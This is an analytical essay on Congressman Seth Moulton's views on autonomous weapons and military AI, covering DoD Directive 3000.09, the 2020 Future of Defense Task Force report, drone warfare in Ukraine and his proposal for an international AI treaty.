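# Seth Moulton on autonomous weapons and a "Geneva Conventions" for military AI

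## Moulton's career and the existing rules on autonomous weapons

Seth Moulton is a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts and a former Marine Corps officer. He argues that the American military should adopt artificial intelligence much faster, and that the United States should lead other countries into a treaty limiting how armies may use it. Both proposals appeared in the 2020 report of the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan House panel he co-chaired. He repeated them at a think-tank event in November 2022, where he asked for an AI component in every new weapons system and for ground rules "agreed to by international treaty" (DefenseScoop, *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption*).

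### From Iraq to the Armed Services Committee

Moulton graduated from Harvard with a physics degree in 2001 and joined the Marines a few months before the attacks of 11 September. He told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that the degree still affects how he works, because Congress decides many questions that depend on science and few of its members have studied it (*Rep. Seth Moulton talks Senate campaign and science policy*, 2026). Between 2003 and 2008 he served four tours in Iraq as an infantry officer, beginning with the invasion. The Boston public broadcaster GBH (2016) reported that he had opposed the war and was motivated by the young Marines under his command.

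He also criticised the war in public. In *No End in Sight*, a 2007 documentary about the occupation, he faulted the government's handling of it. Nearly twenty years later he told The Tech that the war had two "foundational problems": it began with a lie about nuclear weapons, and there was no plan for what would come after the fighting.

Moulton won his House seat in 2014. Since 2015 he has sat on the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version of the yearly defense authorization act. *Seth Moulton*, a profile from the American Institute of Physics, lists him as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the committee's Strategic Forces subcommittee, which oversees nuclear weapons. He also sits on the House select committee on competition with China. He lost a Senate primary in September 2026 and leaves Congress in January 2027.

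Moulton says that Iraq led him into politics, but it is less clear how far it explains his views on autonomous weapons. The fullest evidence comes from two talks he gave in February 2019. In Brookings' *A Conversation on Defense Policy with Rep. Seth Moulton* (2019), he described feeling "let down, even betrayed by political leaders in Washington". He also said that while he was fighting on the ground, insurgents were beating the Americans on the internet. He concluded that the country was preparing for the wrong battlefield and needed to spend far more on autonomous, hypersonic and cyber weapons. A few minutes later he complained that nobody was discussing arms control for the new weapons, and urged the country to consider which limits on AI-powered autonomous weapons would make it safer. He therefore held both parts of his position more than a year before the Task Force reported.

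Two weeks later, in the Hudson Institute's *Conversations on National Security and U.S. Naval Power* (2019), he named AI as the biggest threat to national security and asked whether a drone might do some jobs better than the platoon that used to do them, the kind of platoon he had led. In 2023 he told Fox News that giving dangerous jobs to robots had the obvious advantage of sparing "the lives of young Marines". This argument for using more military machines is the most direct link between his service and his views on them.

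Moulton's worry about machines that kill is less clearly connected to his time in Iraq. In both 2019 talks he recalled that the Marine Corps had taught him to distinguish physical from moral courage, and said his hardest challenges in Iraq had called for both. In May 2023 he told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that one of his two main concerns was "AI that kills without human, and therefore moral, decision making". He did not connect this concern to his experience in Iraq in his prepared remarks of 2019 or in the 2023 interview, though he may well believe that the hardest part of combat is a moral choice, which is lost when a weapon replaces the person who would make it.

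### Degrees of autonomy and the Patriot missile

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses essentially this definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, and so does the legal scholar Heller (2023). Autonomy comes in degrees, usually described by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these labels to the directive's categories.

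With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The machine may search for, track and rank potential targets and steer the missile, but it attacks only what an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The category includes some weapons that nobody supervises after launch. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a missile that homes in on enemy radar. A pilot who believes a radar is in the area launches the missile, which flies some distance before it turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. That radar might be on the roof of a hospital. One approval can also cover a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but under the directive it cannot cover a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

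With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, can work this way. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets them automatically. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is running. The directive counts both arrangements as autonomous because the machine can attack without anyone's approval.

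According to Heller, weapons with a fully autonomous mode have already been used offensively. Moulton calls the most autonomous weapons "killer robots", though he uses the term loosely. In May 2023, he told Berg and Chatterjee (2023) in *AI vs. Nukes*, a Politico newsletter, that the United States basically already had the technology for autonomous drones, and that a robot able to replace an infantryman was probably five or ten years off.

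These labels describe how a crew is using a weapon at a given moment as much as they describe the hardware. The Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, illustrates this. That same month, Moulton cited it to GBH as an example of a mainly autonomous weapon, saying that it acquires targets on its own "but it still requires a human operator to ...".

Moulton described the Patriot with a person in the loop, which is true of one way of running a battery but not of the system in general. He left out the mode in which the person only supervises. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, names the Patriot among the weapons whose modes differ in their level of autonomy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it with the Phalanx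 and the Navy's Aegis as a system that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human.

The omission matters because Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents during the 2003 invasion, in which Moulton served, and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of failures in combat identification, situational awareness, operating protocols, displays, software, and the operators' trust in the system, as summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026). Either the batteries fired automatically, in which case the button Moulton described was not always there, or a person approved the shots and the crew members were killed anyway. In both cases, a button protects people only if the operator has the time and information to overrule the machine and is willing to do so.

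Read strictly, a treaty rule that "a human must approve each attack" would forbid the automatic mode of the air defences that Moulton praised in the same interview for saving thousands of lives. A workable rule would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, or a looser definition of human control.

### What the laws of war already require

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, already govern any attack with any weapon, so every state has some obligations on autonomous weapons even without a new treaty. The three duties that bear most directly on autonomy appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the four 1949 treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of all three duties as binding custom.

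Suppose an armed drone is following a truck that may be carrying ammunition through a market town. The duty of distinction forbids attacking civilians or civilian property, so a person or a machine has to establish that the truck is a military target. The duty of proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires checking the target, choosing the time and weapon that will do the least harm to bystanders, such as by waiting until the truck is out of town, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

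A machine might become very good at recognising trucks, but judging proportionality looks harder. The value of destroying a particular truck on a given day depends on the commander's plan, which a drone's sensors cannot observe. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls human judgment essential for complying with the laws of war. Moulton's view seems more permissive. He told GBH that he fears robots whose makers have not programmed them properly to follow the rules of war, which implies that proper programming is possible. According to Fox News Radio's *The High-Stakes Race To Militarize Artificial Intelligence*, he also believes that using AI on the battlefield could limit civilian casualties.

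The three duties do not rule out autonomous weapons as such. They fall on the people who plan and order attacks, who can sometimes fulfil them in advance. A commander who switches on a ship's defensive gun for ten minutes in empty sea can do most of the necessary thinking beforehand. That would be much harder if the same gun ran for a week beside a busy harbour.

All of these laws limit what fighters may do with whatever weapons they have. Another body of law bans or restricts particular weapons, however carefully anyone uses them. Examples include the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for such bans, told Common Dreams that its work on them had gone ahead even when some major military powers objected. States also banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 UN treaty through which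 governments now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

Moulton's position draws on both traditions without quite separating them. He calls his proposed treaty a "Geneva Conventions" for AI, which suggests rules of conduct, but one of the precedents he cited to The Cipher Brief was the ban on blinding lasers. He also listed two concerns there. One, AI programmed to disregard the conventions on civilian casualties, is about conduct, and existing law already forbids the attacks that would result. The other is about a kind of weapon, AI that kills with no human decision at all, on which existing law places no general ban.

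### Directive 3000.09 after the 2023 revision

The most detailed rules in the United States come from the Department of Defense, which issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre points out that the revision kept this wording from 2012, and that American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

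According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require a human in the loop. A person can satisfy the requirement by assessing the surroundings and choosing to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Berg and Chatterjee noted in 2023 that military officials had nonetheless been promising in public that there would always be a human in the loop when autonomous weapons kill people. That promise went further than the policy. Moulton told Berg and Chatterjee that the Pentagon had not "done much of anything" about the dangers of military AI.

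The directive constrains designers in other ways. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and a geographic area that match the commander's intentions; if it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. The geographic limit was new in 2023. Scharre takes the passage to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and space. Weapons must also pass a legal review and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and the people who use them must follow the laws of war.

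Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, the officials must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target. A substantially modified weapon has to go through the process again.

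The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "materiel", the military's word for equipment as opposed to people. Scharre counts aircraft among the permitted targets, though they often carry people. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode, with an operator watching, would appear to be exempt, even though this type of weapon killed three allied aircrew in 2003. For any other autonomous weapon, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 a single reviewing official has been able to request the waiver.

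The revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and created a working group to guide weapons through the review, but Breaking Defense judged that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Some of the text became looser. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, rather than "ensure" it, and a supervised defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects.

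The directive is also internal policy, not a statute. It covers only the Department of Defense, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic observed, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad. Since the defense authorization act for 2024, the secretary of defense has had to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but does not need their consent. In 2026, the directive was ordered to be revised again.

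## The 2020 task force report and the push to adopt AI faster

Moulton entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination on 22 April 2019. A week later, according to Defense Daily, he told a forum in Washington that the Pentagon should fund unmanned and AI systems ahead of its older programs, and that the government had to rethink arms control for autonomous systems, AI and cyber weapons. He said war between fleets of autonomous weapons was now "merely a matter of development timelines and military budgets". He wanted the defense budget to fall over time because he expected the newer systems to be cheaper. He later put his positions on AI investment and arms control into a House report.

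Moulton's interest in arms control for new weapons predated the campaign. In his talk at Brookings that February, he recalled pressing four years earlier for a worldwide convention to limit the spread of drones, while the United States was far ahead in building them. He conceded that the idea "may or may not have worked". The Task Force proposed the treaty on AI in 2020.

### How the Task Force worked

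Moulton left the presidential race on 23 August 2019, according to Axios' *Seth Moulton on the issues, in under 500 words* (2019). In October, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Democrat Adam Smith and Republican Mac Thornberry, set up the Future of Defense Task Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Armed Services Committee Forms Task Force to Study Future Defense Needs* reported that its first hearing was on 29 October. The committee gave the task force three months, with the option of three more (House Armed Services Committee, 2019), but the co-chairs did not release its report until 29 September 2020.

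The panel had four members from each party. Susan Davis, Chrissy Houlahan and Elissa Slotkin joined Moulton on the Democratic side; Scott DesJarlais, Paul Mitchell and Michael Waltz joined Jim Banks on the Republican side. They met weekly, attended classified briefings, and visited Silicon Valley and allied countries. Banks said that few issues had been contentious.

The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) made 14 recommendations, the first two of which concern artificial intelligence. It also wanted the country to spend at least one per cent of its economic output on government-backed basic research, expand voluntary national service, and replace the authorization for military force that Congress had passed after the attacks of 2001.

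### Recommendations I and II

Recommendation I was to win the AI race "using the Manhattan Project as a model", after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The Task Force thought the main obstacle was cultural resistance inside the Pentagon. To overcome it, the Task Force proposed requiring every major weapons program to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving money. It also proposed requiring new major programs to be "AI-ready" and fit into the networks that link the services. Finally, it proposed giving the Pentagon more authority to try out nearly finished technology, so that it could field useful systems sooner and with less risk.

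Banks thought the first remedy might be the most important line in the report. At a Hudson Institute event in October 2020, whose transcript Clark and Patt (2020) published as *Rising to the Challenge*, he argued that the buying process was the only place where Congress could force change on a Pentagon that ignored the powers it already had. The remedy is a modest rule, though, because a program office could study an autonomous alternative, reject it and buy the crewed aircraft it had wanted from the start.

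Bryan Clark, one of the two hosts, asked whether the Manhattan Project was the right model for a technology that already existed and mostly needed to be adopted. Moulton replied that physicists had understood nuclear technology too, and that the task had been to put it to use before the Germans did. He added that fitting existing AI into current military uses "would be going backwards" and that the services should first work out new ways of fighting and then find the technology for them. Dan Patt, the other host, pointed out that major programs usually start from an old concept and improve its performance. Banks answered that the rule he valued was "just the start". If Patt and Moulton are right, that rule applies too late, after a service has already decided what kind of weapon it wants.

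Recommendation II was that the United States should lead in writing and ratifying a global treaty on AI, covering civilian as well as military use. The Task Force named three models: the Geneva Conventions, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It attached four conditions:

- Democratic countries should lead the drafting, and the treaty should establish accountability, promote transparency, ensure fairness and limit harmful uses.
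- It should create an international code of ethics and privacy protections that secures personal freedom everywhere.
- The parties must be able to amend the text as the technology advances.
- The stated goal must be for all nations to sign, especially those that develop and use AI.

Autonomous weapons are not on this list. The chapter on emerging technologies helps explain why. The Task Force thought AI differed from other new technologies in its capacity to damage democracy by suppressing personal freedom. More than a third of countries already used some form of AI surveillance, and China was a primary exporter of the equipment. When the chapter returns to the idea of a global compact, the only danger it names is the infringement of personal liberty. The treaty Moulton endorsed in 2020 was thus largely about surveillance and rights, and the "killer robots" that dominate his interviews from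 2023 were a smaller part of it.

The chapter deals briefly with autonomous weapons and takes no side. It says they might reduce casualties by telling combatants from civilians more accurately, or armies might use them indiscriminately "on a new and horrific scale". The Task Force noted that about 25 countries had called for a ban, that the United States opposed one, and that the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was open to broad interpretation. It advised lawmakers to weigh the moral and legal questions and to invest in defences against such weapons in the meantime.

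### Where the two recommendations conflict

Moulton connected the two recommendations through the history of the atomic bomb. At the Hudson event he borrowed a point from Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defense secretary, that the Manhattan Project scientists later devoted their lives to making sure nobody used the bomb they had built. A country that leads in a technology knows what the technology can do and has something to offer in negotiations. On this view, Recommendation I comes first because it makes Recommendation II possible. In 2023 Moulton told Berg and Chatterjee that the United States was "losing the leverage" to help set international standards because its adversaries were in a real race with it.

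The argument is reasonable about American influence but weaker on why other countries would sign. The Task Force wrote that the winner of the AI race would hold a "critical, and perhaps insurmountable" advantage. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits while it is ahead, and even less while it is behind, since the limits might keep it there. Moulton holds that a treaty would help the United States against China, which, if anything, gives Beijing a reason to be wary. The privacy code adds another difficulty, because the Task Force wanted China to sign a text protecting freedoms that, by the Task Force's own account, China's surveillance exports endanger.

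Congress could impose the buying rule in a single yearly defense act, but a global treaty takes years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. By the time negotiators agreed on limits for AI, the Pentagon and its rivals would have built a generation of weapons around it. An amendable treaty can be updated to cover technology that nobody foresaw, but it does less about weapons that the parties already own and rely on.

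The two demands are still compatible, because a military can adopt AI for logistics, intelligence and flying aircraft while accepting a rule about who decides to kill. But the Task Force did not say which uses it wanted to speed up and which it wanted to restrain. Without that distinction, a program manager can find plenty of reasons in the report to buy an autonomous weapon and no firm reason not to.

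### Reception

Moulton presented the report as proof of consensus, saying in remarks quoted by MeriTalk that both parties in Congress agreed on the way ahead for the first time. He also warned that the world order would shift towards authoritarianism if the country failed to act, according to Medill National Security Zone's *U.S. must prioritize AI in race to defend against Russia, China*. The trade press concentrated on modernisation. Nextgov's *Lawmakers push for 'attitudinal' shift at the Pentagon in new report* (2020) described the report as a challenge to the Pentagon to take new technology seriously, especially AI and unmanned systems.

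The New York Times was more sceptical, in an article that the Office of Rep. Seth Moulton reposted as *Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020). It noted that the panel had not named a single weapon to retire. It also questioned whether a treaty would be useful, because nuclear and chemical weapons were largely in the hands of states, while criminals, terrorists and teenagers had cyberweapons and AI techniques. The Task Force had partly conceded this when it wrote that private development would give non-state groups access to many of the new technologies, yet its treaty has no provision for them. The objection is stronger against a treaty on AI in general than against one on military weapons, because a teenager with a laptop cannot field a squadron of armed aircraft, although cheap drones have made armed aircraft easier to obtain.

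The Times was also surprised that Republicans had signed, since the Trump administration disliked global codes and had resisted treaties on cyberweapons and AI. When asked about this, Banks said the members were "pushing for a different path at the Pentagon" and avoided criticising the White House. His answer explains why he supported modernisation, but not why he supported a treaty. At the Hudson event a month later, he listed his four main lessons from the report: an AI revolution, protection of critical technology, partnerships with companies and universities, and a better-trained workforce. Moulton, not Banks, brought up treaties. The Republicans did sign Recommendation II, but there is little sign that Banks, at least, considered it a priority.

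### What Congress and the Pentagon did next

In March 2022 the co-chairs published a scorecard. By their count, Congress and the executive branch had fully or nearly carried out 14 of the 2020 report's 55 detailed recommendations and had started or partly carried out another 34, which leaves seven untouched (Office of Rep. Seth Moulton, *Moulton and Banks Release Future of Defense Task Force Implementation Report*, 2022). The four achievements they singled out came from the defense authorization act for 2022. It required the Pentagon to report on its legacy systems, to appoint an officer to recruit civilians with digital skills, and to keep an up-to-date science and technology strategy, and it created an independent commission on biotechnology.

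Neither the rule on AI alternatives nor the treaty is among those four. Moulton's later remarks suggest that he was still waiting for both. DefenseScoop reported that in November 2022 he told the Hudson Institute that lawmakers were looking for ways "to just force DOD to do this", and that the country was doing "next to nothing" on international rules. The House members who recommended the treaty had no vote on it, because presidents negotiate treaties and the Senate approves them.

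In May 2023 Moulton told GBH that three years had passed since the report and "the Pentagon has done almost nothing". Fourteen months earlier he had called the progress "impressive". The remarks conflict less than they seem to, because in 2022 he was praising the national security community as a whole, and his four examples were all acts of Congress. But "almost nothing" understates what the Pentagon had done. It adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, before the Task Force reported, so those don't count as progress since the report. In 2022, however, it opened a central AI office with a division for responsible AI, and that June the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed a strategy for putting the principles into practice. The department revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, which Fortune (2023) took as confirmation that the military was intensifying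 its commitment to such weapons.

Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* put the number of AI-related military projects at 800 or more by late 2023. It criticized the Pentagon for investing quietly without adopting clear rules, whereas part of Moulton's complaint was that the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly. The number of projects is weak evidence of how many weapons reached the troops, so Moulton could fairly answer that the Pentagon was experimenting widely but fielding little. His charge holds up best on international rules, for which the White House and the State Department are mainly responsible.

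He also told Berg and Chatterjee that the United States was spending "half as much as China" on AI as a share of its defence spending. He gave no source, and the claim is hard to check because China does not publish what its military spends on AI and the two countries may not count the same things. Even if he was right, China was not necessarily spending more money on AI. Moulton put the Pentagon's budget at $760 billion. China's announced defence budget for 2023 was less than a third of that, so at half the share the United States would still have spent over one and a half times as much on AI. Outside estimates of China's real military spending are higher, which would narrow or close the gap. The figure better supports an argument about priorities, which is how Moulton has tended to use budget numbers. In 2019 he said that the country could be "way ahead" on $650 billion if it bought the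 right things.

### Pilotless aircraft and the service chiefs

In November 2022, Moulton based his case for adopting AI faster on aircraft. He cited the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2020, a program built by Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a flight simulator. Moulton also pointed out that computers fly most of a commercial flight. "No matter how you look at it, the AI wins", he said, and he thought a military serious about the future would be developing far more pilotless aircraft.

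The trials support a narrower conclusion. They were simulated close-range gun fights, and the software was told exactly where its opponent was, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors. The airliner comparison has a similar weakness, because nobody is trying to deceive or shoot down the autopilot. Both examples do show that a machine can handle an aircraft very well. This is compatible with the limits Moulton wants, because a pilotless aircraft can still wait for a person to approve its shots. In a dogfight, however, much of the machine's advantage comes from reacting faster than people can, and waiting for approval would lose some of it. In this case his push for faster adoption conflicts with the limits he wants, and he did not say how he would resolve this.

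The Task Force had looked to Congress to push the Pentagon, but by the spring of 2023 Moulton was looking instead to the heads of the individual services. He told The Cipher Brief that he had been privately encouraging them to "get ahead of the Pentagon" and compete to be the first to adopt AI effectively. His model was Force Design 2030, the plan under which the Marine Corps had reorganised itself for a conflict with China without waiting for orders from above.

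This put him at odds with Rob Wittman, the Virginia Republican who was vice chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Wittman wanted to set up a central Pentagon office for AI. Moulton liked "jumpstarting thinking" on the subject, but he feared an office that would immediately exert too much control over the services and worried that regulation from the top could slow them down further. He acknowledged that competition might cost more and duplicate work.

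He had seen the effects of poor coordination himself. In 2020 he praised Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that had quickly and cheaply built a better supply system for the F-35 fighter. When he visited, his first question was how the other services that fly the F-35 would get it. Letting each service go its own way makes that problem worse. It is also in tension with his complaint to Berg and Chatterjee that the services had "no direction whatsoever, no guidance" from the Pentagon. Faster adoption may be worth weaker coordination for ordinary software, but the trade is riskier for autonomous weapons, because the senior review under Directive 3000.09 is a form of central control, and a service in a hurry to be first has an incentive to treat it as an obstacle.

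### Did Ukraine validate the report?

Moulton told The Cipher Brief in May 2023 that the war in Ukraine had "completely validated" the Task Force's conclusion. He said the Ukrainians were winning because they embraced new technology while Russia was "still fighting like it's 1985". Where neither side had innovated, he said, they were stuck in trenches and artillery duels, with losses that showed why nobody should want to fight that way.

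The two reasons leave little that could have counted against the report, since success with new weapons and stalemate with old ones both confirm it. The first reason also became less convincing when the Ukrainian offensive that began the following month stalled in front of Russian minefields and trenches. Russia had been sending Iranian-designed attack drones against Ukrainian cities since the previous autumn, so it was not simply refighting the Cold War. And the Patriot, one of the weapons that Moulton credited with saving thousands of lives, entered service in the 1980s.

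The Task Force also predicted that future wars would begin with attacks on satellites and networks rather than with bombing followed by a ground assault. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did begin with a cyberattack, which knocked out modems on a satellite network Ukraine was using, but missile strikes, helicopter landings and columns of tanks followed about an hour later.

The report did better with what it called the "David and Goliath paradigm", in which weaker forces would build "nimble and inexpensive sling shots" and leave their opponents to buy the large, costly weapons. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked strategic bombers on airfields deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled in by truck. President Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own operator. The attack is a strong illustration of the Task Force's case against relying on a few expensive platforms,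 but it is weaker evidence for autonomy because people were flying the drones.

A year later, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Asia Times, which drew on reporting by The New York Times, the Russians had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and on the approach an AI system chose the exact target by itself, probably propane tanks that it had learned to recognise. Russia had by then adopted the technology that Moulton accused it of neglecting. The attack fits the darker of the two futures in the Task Force's chapter on autonomous weapons, which Moulton did not mention when he said that Ukraine had proved the report right.

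The strike is a hard case for the rule that a person must approve each attack, because a person chose the petrol station but software chose the tanks. If the station counts as the target, a human made the decision and the drone only refined its aim. If the tanks do, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because it selected and attacked them without further human action.

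## Moulton's argument for a "Geneva Conventions" of AI

Moulton made his fullest public case for a treaty in May 2023, three years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. He wrote in a Boston Globe op-ed on 24 May that "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons", and defended the claim over the next week in interviews with GBH, Politico and The Cipher Brief. He had already made much of the argument to Fox News that spring, and in the Hudson Institute's public conversation *Exploiting Commercial Innovation to Regain Military Advantage* on 22 November 2022. MassLive's *Congressman Seth Moulton concerned US falling behind other countries in AI* (2023) quotes the op-ed's main warning that if the United States fell short in the AI arms race, "someone else will set the moral guardrails for its use", and it would then be very hard to pull back.

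### Two principles for the most dangerous uses

Moulton told The Cipher Brief that no AI should make life-or-death decisions without a human, and that nobody should program AI to disregard the conventions that limit civilian casualties. He called these two principles a "quick take" and said there were probably more.

The first principle forbids a drone that picks its own targets, even if it never breaks the laws of war. The second forbids a drone built to disregard harm to bystanders, even if it fires only when an operator approves. The second mostly restates existing law, so the first is the new demand and the harder one to apply. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* raises two difficult cases: an attack that moves too fast for people to respond, and an enemy who cuts the link between the operator and the weapon. If a drone must stop attacking whenever it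 loses contact, a cheap radio jammer is a good defence against it. Moulton did not say what a drone should do when it loses contact.

Moulton wanted rules only for the most dangerous uses of AI. He told MassLive that Congress would never keep up with the industry and should concentrate on "the edge cases". He said that trying to stay ahead of every innovation sounded "hopeless", and he did not want to slow research that might cure cancer. He named warfare and disinformation as extreme risks when speaking to GBH.

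This is much narrower than the treaty proposed in 2020, which would also have covered civilian AI and privacy. It is easier to negotiate because it would not require China to change how it governs its own citizens. But civilian companies are already working on software that finds and tracks objects by itself, as Semafor points out, so restricting the technology would also restrict ordinary products. A treaty would have to restrict how armies use it instead.

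### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Moulton mainly compares how people responded to nuclear weapons and to AI. He told Berg and Chatterjee that as soon as the United States had nuclear weapons "there was a massive effort to curtail their use", led by the scientists who had developed them. He had seen nothing comparable for AI, which he called "much more dangerous". At the Hudson Institute in 2022, he had already warned that AI-enabled weapons might eventually become more dangerous than atomic ones, according to DefenseScoop. An unsigned account of that talk, *US lawmaker artificial intelligence could take over world more dangerous than nukes* (2022), quotes him as arguing that AI systems "would be even more dangerous than nuclear weapons" and that AI weapons could take over the world in 50 to 100 years.

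A lack of effort to control a weapon makes its danger harder to manage but does not make the weapon more destructive. The early effort to control nuclear arms mostly failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. No treaty limited nuclear testing until 1963, and by 1967 the American stockpile had passed 31,000 warheads. Moulton told The Cipher Brief that nuclear agreements had "largely stood the test of time" and had prevented the use of the weapons, but fear of retaliation may explain their non-use at least as well. The International Peace Institute's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2017) described nuclear weapons as the biggest gap in the world's disarmament and non-proliferation rules.

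Moulton also understated how much people had already done about AI. Human rights groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the next year. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. When industry leaders warned in May 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, Moulton wondered where they had been "three years ago, or even five years ago". One of those leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed the 2015 letter. Moulton was right that none of this had produced a treaty, but this was not for lack of concerned scientists.

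A more serious problem is that AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in July 2023, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said AI would match nuclear weapons in impact but was likely to be ubiquitous. He pointed to a language model that the United Arab Emirates had released for anyone to download. Klon Kitchen, a technology analyst, called this "instant proliferation", because private firms develop most AI for commercial purposes and often publish it. Both thought that good military data would still give some countries an advantage. A treaty could perhaps limit the sharing of such data, but it could not recall models that had already been released.

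The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Today's AI Threat* adds that equating AI with a nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. This criticism applies to Moulton because he uses the Manhattan Project as a model for winning the AI race and the scientists' later regrets as a model for restraining it. A government that takes the comparison seriously has reason to sign a treaty, but also to build the weapon first.

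### How a treaty would help the United States

At the Hudson Institute, Moulton called rules on military AI "a national security imperative, not just a human imperative". His reasoning there and in the Fox News interview has four steps:

1. The United States will restrain its AI weapons whatever other countries do.
2. China and Russia will restrain theirs less, because they care less about civilian casualties.
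3. Weapons with fewer restraints are more lethal.
4. Without common rules the United States will therefore be at a disadvantage, and a treaty would reduce it by holding rivals to similar limits.

The third step treats sparing bystanders and keeping a human operator as the same kind of restraint. A robot that shoots at everyone is more lethal, but it is worse at defeating an enemy army because it uses ammunition on bystanders. Removing the human operator has a clearer military benefit, because the weapon can react faster and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. The argument is therefore stronger for Moulton's first principle than for his second.

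Moulton's argument begins with a prediction about future American governments. He told Fox News he trusted that the United States did not want AI making military decisions on its own. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already permits some weapons to attack without a person's approval, and the Pentagon can change it.

If the prediction is right, Moulton's case is stronger, because the United States would lose nothing by promising what it already intended to do, and even partial compliance by China would be a gain. But this holds only if the treaty requires no more than the United States already accepts, and a strict rule of human approval for every attack would require much more.

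### Why China and Russia might sign

States that are indifferent to civilians have no humanitarian reason to join the treaty. If Moulton is right that restraint makes weapons less effective, they also have a military reason to stay out, because they would lose an advantage by joining.

He told Berg and Chatterjee that a convention was plausible because "everybody fundamentally recognizes the risk". Even an indifferent government may fear a weapon that attacks its own troops or starts a war by accident. A treaty based on those fears would deal with reliability and escalation first, and might do little for civilians. At the July hearing, Representative Matt Gaetz relayed Elon Musk's argument that China and the United States share an interest in keeping control of AI. Wang replied that it would be "a stretch" to say they were on the same team.

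Moulton's best historical reply is that enemies have made such agreements before. He cited the nuclear deals of the Cold War and the tensions under which governments negotiated the Geneva Conventions. Delegates met in Geneva in April 1949, while the Soviet blockade of Berlin was still in force. But his agreement would be harder to verify than the treaties limiting long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's launchers from satellites, but satellite images cannot show whether a drone needs permission to fire.

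He also argued that imperfect rules are worth having, telling Fox News that countries have violated the Geneva Conventions "but they've helped a lot". This is a good argument if the goal is fewer civilian deaths, but a weaker one if the goal is military parity, because a rival who cheats keeps part of the advantage.

Moulton also argued that the United States should act soon because its leverage was fading as rivals improved. The nuclear record suggests instead that rivals become more willing to accept limits as they catch up. The Soviet Union rejected limits when the United States had a monopoly and accepted them once it had a large arsenal of its own. China might also prefer to negotiate later, and it would have more reason to wait if democracies wrote the text. Moulton proposed that approach in 2020, when he told Clark and Patt that China must not set "the rules of the road", but by 2023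 he told The Cipher Brief that an "American-centric" view missed the point and that everyone had to come together.

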